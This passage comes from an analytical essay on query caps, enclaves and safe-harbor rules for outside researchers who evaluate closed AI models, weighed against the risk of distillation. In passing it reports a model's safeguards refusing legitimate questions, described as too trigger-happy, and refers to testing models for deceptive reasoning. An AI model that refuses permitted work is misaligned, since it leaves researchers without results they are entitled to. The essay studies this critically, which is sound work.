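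Anthropic kept the restriction itself. In The Batch's *Testing Mythos and Fable, Moving Beyond SWE-bench, Nvidia's Open Contender*, Andrew Ng objected that Anthropic was using safety arguments to hold back possible competitors after benefiting from open research. Fortune (2026) reported that even Andrej Karpathy, who had just joined Anthropic, called Fable's safeguards in general "a little too trigger-happy".

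In both cases, the filters reacted to what the user was working on, not to the number of exchanges. A student with a small project could therefore trigger them, while someone collecting a thousand mathematics solutions did not.

### The case for protecting good-faith research

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a legal and a technical protection for researchers. Under the legal protection, a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. Under the technical protection, it also promises not to suspend their accounts for that work. Universities or other independent bodies could help decide who qualifies, and suspended researchers could appeal.

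Security research offers a partial precedent. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal computer-crime law, but companies can still sue researchers or close their accounts. Since providers act against suspected copiers mostly by closing or restricting accounts, protection against losing access would help most researchers more than a promise not to sue.

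The argument for protecting researchers is strongest when the provider might not welcome their work. A company has more reason to fund a study that makes its model safer than to help someone show that the model treats poor patients worse. The researcher has no defence if the company can end such a study by calling it suspicious and query volume can't show that it is honest.

A copier could claim to be a researcher, as the fraudulent accounts show, and an unconditional promise never to suspend research accounts would give him time to finish. Advance registration partly solves this problem. A researcher who files a design of 1,000 cases, 32 versions, six samples and nine models has explained the 1.7 million outputs before the first one arrives, and the provider can ask questions if the prompts are competition mathematics instead. Registration does not stop a researcher from running an approved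 benchmark and then training on the results. It also tells the provider in advance what critics are looking for, which is a good reason for an independent body to hold the designs.

Disclosing any restriction would burden providers less, and tests of Fable show why evaluators need that disclosure. The Batch reports that Vals AI, a testing company, could see when Fable refused a question, so it published two scores. On GPQA, a science test, Fable scored 93.18% when an older Claude model answered the questions Fable had refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Readers can choose the score that suits their purpose. If Fable had instead given worse answers without notice, Vals would have had one misleading score and no reason to doubt it.

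Giving notice lets a copier know that the provider has spotted him, which is why the American agencies advise against it for confirmed distillers. That objection is weak for verified researchers, since the provider already knows who they are. But the logs a provider would need to tell research from copying can keep some researchers away. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests on Fable because Anthropic required every user to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, and the foundation didn't want to expose its private questions.

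## What limit per researcher would stop copying, and at what cost?

If volume can't separate researchers from copiers, the same cap has to apply to both. The total that a group can collect is

$$T = C \times n \times m$$

where *C* is the number of exchanges each person may make in a month, *n* is the number of people who pool their answers, and *m* is the number of months. Take a cap of 500 a month as an example. One person collects 1,000 answers, enough to copy a narrow skill, in two months. Twenty people collect 10,000 a month, so they pass 1,000 almost at once but need 100 months, more than eight years, to reach a million.

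The next table shows how many months of allowance, rounded up, it would take under this cap to reach each copying threshold or run each of the studies described earlier.

| Job | Exchanges | One person | Twenty people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying competition mathematics | 1,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Copying long agent work, 10,000 tasks | 500,000 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Copying broad reasoning | 1 million | 2,000 | 100 |
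| MATH-500 with 16 attempts per question | 8,000 | 16 | 1 |
| Automated audit of one model | 16,650 | 34 | 2 |
| Seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 tries | 30,000 | 60 | 3 |
| Medical bias study of one model | 189,000 | 378 | 19 |

A doctoral student working alone could copy a narrow skill in two months but would need more than a year for the mathematics benchmark and 31 years for the bias study. Lowering the cap doesn't help, because keeping twenty people below 1,000 answers for a year would mean limiting each person to four exchanges a month, which is too few for almost any research.

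A limit meant to stop broad copying can be higher. At 5,000 exchanges a month, the student could finish the benchmark in two months, the audit in four and the search for rare behaviour in six. Twenty people pooling answers would still need ten months to collect a million. The bias study would take one person more than three years, so the largest studies would need a team or an exception to the limit.

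A cap would also restrict researchers who use a model as a tool rather than study it. *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 essay on outside safety researchers, ranks price and rate limits only fourth among five barriers to access, behind companies not releasing models, releasing them late, and adding safeguards to them. But if an agent task takes 50 exchanges, a cap of 500 exchanges a month would cover ten tasks, and someone who programs with an agent could use that up in a day.

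### The same cap in tokens

Five hundred solutions of the length used for s1 contain about 2.35 million tokens. If the provider capped each person at that many tokens a month instead of 500 exchanges, copying competition mathematics would take just as long, but the time needed for other jobs would change a great deal. This table counts only new text, not the history that an agent resends at each step.

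| Job | People | Months at 500 exchanges each | Months at 2.35 million tokens each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical bias study of one model | 1 | 378 | 9 |
| Testing an agent on 100 tasks | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| Copying long agent work, 10,000 tasks | 20 | 50 | 22 |
| Copying broad reasoning, 1.2 million long answers | 20 | 120 | 213 |

The token cap is much looser for the bias study, whose answers are short, and stricter for someone collecting long reasoning. The bias study's token count is an estimate. The cap protects less against copying agent work, because each step adds little new text. If the provider also counted the resent history, twenty people would need more than 500 months to copy agent work, but one person would need about nine years to run the legitimate test of 100 tasks.

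Counting input would also restrict grading. CNAS points out that using a closed model as a grader probably has a different effect on problems that take 10,000 tokens to solve than on problems that take 10 million. If the grader has to read the whole attempt, one person's monthly allowance would cover about 235 short attempts, but a single long one would use more than four months' allowance.

The token threshold for broad copying is no more exact than the one for exchanges. The fine-tuning set for DeepSeek's R1 contains 4.3 billion tokens if calculated from DeepSeek's averages, or 6.4 billion according to an estimate that CNAS takes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Twenty people would need about 7.6 years to collect the smaller number of tokens and 11 years to collect the larger.

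### What would reverse the result

This calculation holds only for a vetted programme, because it depends on *n* staying small. If the 24,000 accounts in Anthropic's February accusation had each been limited to 500 exchanges a month, they could still have collected 12 million a month between them, and would have needed about 40 days to reach the 16 million that Anthropic reported.

The thresholds could also be wrong. If 100,000 well-chosen answers followed by reinforcement learning were enough to copy broad reasoning, twenty people at 5,000 a month would collect them in one month, and the cap would no longer usefully slow broad copying. But a narrow skill could take more answers than assumed. A student model that lacks the underlying knowledge might need 100,000 answers to learn it, and twenty people limited to 500 exchanges a month would need ten months to collect them.

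Training on more answers doesn't always make a better copy. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tested four methods of copying a model with budgets from 100 to 10,000 queries. As the budget grew, the copy's ability stayed about level with one method, improved slightly with another and fell with the other two. The fall with Model Leeching, one of those two, was steepest between 1,000 and 10,000 queries. Even with the first two methods, the copy resembled the original much less at 10,000 queries, and its answers were worse. The paper concludes that the effect of a budget depends on how the copier chooses queries and trains on the answers.

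This result offers a provider little protection, because a copier who finds that 10,000 answers make the student model worse can train on 1,000 of them instead. But it suggests that raising a cap from 1,000 to 10,000 answers may give a copier much less than ten times the benefit, while a researcher measuring rare behaviour gets the full benefit of the larger sample.

### What a cap adds when other teachers exist

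Libon and colleagues recommend that tests of a defence base the copier's budgets on what he could afford, compared with the cost of his next-best alternative. Their example is training a comparable model from scratch, but for many skills the cheaper alternative is an open model that he can download and query without limit.

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index of general ability, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and 7 points. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used another index and found that the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

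If an open model will match today's closed model in *L* months, a cap that delays copying for longer than that adds little. The provider can therefore set the cap at

$$C = \frac{N}{n \times L}$$

where *N* is the number of answers the copier needs. For a million answers, twenty people and a lag of four months, *C* is 12,500 exchanges per person per month, 25 times the cap in the first example. One person could then run the mathematics benchmark in a month, the audit in two and the search for rare behaviour in three. For a narrow skill that takes 1,000 answers, the same formula gives a cap of about 12 a month.

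The four-month figure may be too low. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post that compares public benchmarks with private ones, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. With a lag of eight months, the cap for broad copying would be 6,250. The lag is the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched, which isn't necessarily how long open models will take to match today's best. In yaroslavvb's June comparison, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60.

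Several developers of leading open models, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, have been accused of distilling closed ones. If the accusations are right and distillation helps them keep up, effective limits would lengthen the lag and protect closed models' lead for more than four months, though nobody knows how much more.

Open models such as R1 and its successors can already be used to train other models in competition mathematics, so a cap on a closed model's mathematics answers protects almost nothing, and it stops researchers from running ordinary benchmarks. The cap also burdens researchers more than copiers, who can switch to an open model when they run out of Claude answers. A researcher testing whether Claude treats poor patients worse has to query Claude itself.

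A closed model still has something to protect in several cases:

- **Abilities where open models are further behind.** Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the lag at 6 to 7 months in cyber skills, as of October 2026, and about 7 months in a visual test that uses photographs of furniture assembly.
- **Unreleased models.** *Model access for third-parties* guesses that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months. Adding Epoch AI's four months would put open models seven to ten months behind what an outside evaluator might see before release.
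- **Restricted abilities.** A company may release a model but block its most dangerous skills for ordinary customers. An evaluator who tests the model without those safeguards can collect answers that no customer can buy, and perhaps no open model can give.
- **Richer outputs.** Research access may include raw reasoning or token probabilities, which customers don't get. An open teacher offers both, but only its own.

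A strict limit is easier to justify in these cases, and it affects fewer people. A provider could apply strict caps only to the skills and outputs on this list and keep its normal customer limits for general questions.

### Limits on institutions, subjects and studies

The simplest change is to set the limit per institution instead of per researcher. A laboratory of twenty people with a shared cap of 10,000 queries a month can collect as many answers as it could under individual caps of 500, but hiring a twenty-first person doesn't raise the total. The group can also use a whole month's allowance on one large study. However, its members have to compete for the quota, and a small university gets as much as a large one unless the provider adjusts for size. Several institutions could still pool their answers.

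A cap per project fits a study's needs better, as long as usage totals carry over when the same people start another project or split one up.

Limits set by subject would let the bias study collect 189,000 medical answers while giving a researcher who evaluates cyberattacks only a few hundred. The provider would need a classifier that recognizes the protected skill, and the limits would most restrict the safety researchers who study that skill. Subjects also overlap, so someone who is refused answers in one field might still train a model on part of it using answers from another. In the OpenThoughts experiments, a student model trained only on mathematics improved by almost 24 points in science.

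The provider could instead set a low default and raise it for researchers who register a study plan in advance. The controls suggested by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* include need-to-know approval, API endpoints restricted to the agreed task, reviews of query patterns, and credentials that expire automatically, which limits *m* in the formula. Review takes time for both the provider and the researcher, and research plans often change, so the reviewer would have to answer quickly when a surprising result called for another 50,000 queries.

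### Answers to read and answers to keep

All these designs limit the number of answers a researcher receives, but a copier needs answers that can be used for training. In an enclave, the operator can let a researcher generate a million answers and read any of them, then limit what leaves. The bias study might export the rates of ten recommendations for each of 32 versions of a patient, which is 320 numbers in total. Nobody could train a useful student model on those, and the researcher would still have the main result.

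Letting researchers read answers on a screen still carries some risk of copying. A thousand s1 solutions come to about 3.5 million words, which someone could photograph in about 20 hours at 500 words and ten seconds per picture. That is feasible for copying a narrow skill, but a million answers would take far too long. The operator could reduce the risk by limiting how much full text each person can display in a day.

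Exporting scores can be riskier than it looks, because grading is one way to distil a model. If a researcher has the closed model grade 10,000 attempts by his own student model and exports a score for each, he can use those scores to train the student by reinforcement learning. A single average for the whole batch would be almost useless for this. The operator should therefore release only aggregate scores by default and closely review any request for individual scores, especially when the closed model did the grading.

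Researchers need to keep some answers, because a paper about deception in a model's reasoning is hard to believe without examples. But the cap formula also applies to exported answers. If each of twenty people may export 50 worked solutions a month, the group has 1,000 after one month. An export allowance needs a total for the whole group that does not reset between studies, and it can allow more refusals and one-word classifications than worked solutions.

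Outside an enclave, the provider has to rely on promises. Hurel and colleagues suggest rules on storing and keeping transcripts, requirements to destroy data, and a contractual ban on "distillation-style" logging during an evaluation. These would deter an established institute because it has a reputation to lose, but a provider can't check that someone has deleted every copy. Scientists also normally log every exchange, so the contract would have to define carefully which logging it bans.

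The enclave also makes research harder to check. Kapoor and colleagues published all their logs, so other researchers could look for mistakes in them. If only a summary leaves the enclave, outsiders have to trust it. An operator could keep the full record and let a second team check it, but that team would need the same company's permission.

| Design | Protection | Burden on research | Way round it |
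|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per person | Weak for narrow skills, useful for broad copying by small groups | Heavy for people working alone | Recruit more people |
| Cap per institution | Better, since extra members add nothing | Colleagues compete for the quota | Pool between institutions |
| Cap per project | Weak unless totals carry over | Light if the cap fits the study | Split or restart projects |
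| Cap on tokens | Good against long reasoning, weaker for agent work unless input counts | Light for short answers, heavy for agents if input counts | Ask for shorter answers |
| Cap by subject | Good if the provider can recognize a rare skill | Heavy in that subject, light elsewhere | Disguise prompts or use related subjects |
| Larger quota after review | Depends on the reviewer and on later checks | Delay and disclosure of plans | Train on the results of an approved benchmark |
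| Enclave that releases summaries | Strongest | Slow to set up, and hard for others to verify | Photograph answers or export individual scores |

The last two designs work well together. A reviewer can more readily approve a large number of exchanges if the answers stay inside the enclave. The provider can give small studies an ordinary account with a modest cap, so a student with 500 questions doesn't have to apply for enclave access.

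### Limits that exist or that people have proposed

Few published schemes for outside researchers give a number of queries. The National Research Platform (NRP), a shared computing service for American researchers, sets numerical limits on simultaneous requests. NRP's *Fair use* allows each person 2 at a time for Kimi, 4 for GLM-4.7 and MiniMax-M2, and 16 for some Qwen models and gpt-oss. Anyone who needs more has to arrange it with the administrators in advance or run their own copy of a model.

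These limits exist to share the machines fairly. The models' weights are public, so the limits don't need to prevent distillation, and they would be too loose to do so anyway. If each answer took a minute, two simultaneous requests running nonstop would produce 86,400 answers a month, and sixteen would produce about 690,000. When NRP published the limits, it did not yet enforce them automatically.

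The companies' own programmes mostly control who gets access. Anthropic asks applicants for details of their team and research topic (*What is the External Researcher Access Program?*). OpenAI invited safety researchers to apply to test its next models before release (*Early access for safety testing*).

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) comes closest to proposing a cap designed to prevent copying. It proposes giving evaluators access to sensitive material, such as hidden reasoning, for a fixed period and at a controlled query volume, to reduce the risk of "large-scale extraction". Its precedent is Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour and had rate-limited access to the internal reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. The proposal doesn't specify a safe number of queries.

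Hurel and colleagues also recommend limiting API access but don't give a number. Their work was supported by Google and drew on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. They rate the theft of a model through ordinary queries as a medium risk, which by their definition means that query access helps a thief but isn't the main method. This is reasonable for their category of model theft, which includes stealing the weights. For distillation alone, queries are the main method, so the same definition would make the risk high. They describe their ratings as indicative.

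Other proposals concern how the rules are made. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which scores developers on openness, gives them credit for outside access even if they limit queries, provided the limits are transparent. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) recommends an access programme with an independent mediator, which could keep a company from using a quota to block a study it doesn't want. CNAS wants the American government's AI standards centre to develop guidance on rate limits as a defence against distillation, again without suggesting a figure.

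No published scheme seems to base its limit on distillation experiments. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists as an open question how different forms of access affect the risk of "model theft or duplication". The training experiments since then give rough thresholds for a few skills, but an operator setting a cap today would still have to guess how many people might pool their answers and how long its model would stay ahead of open models.
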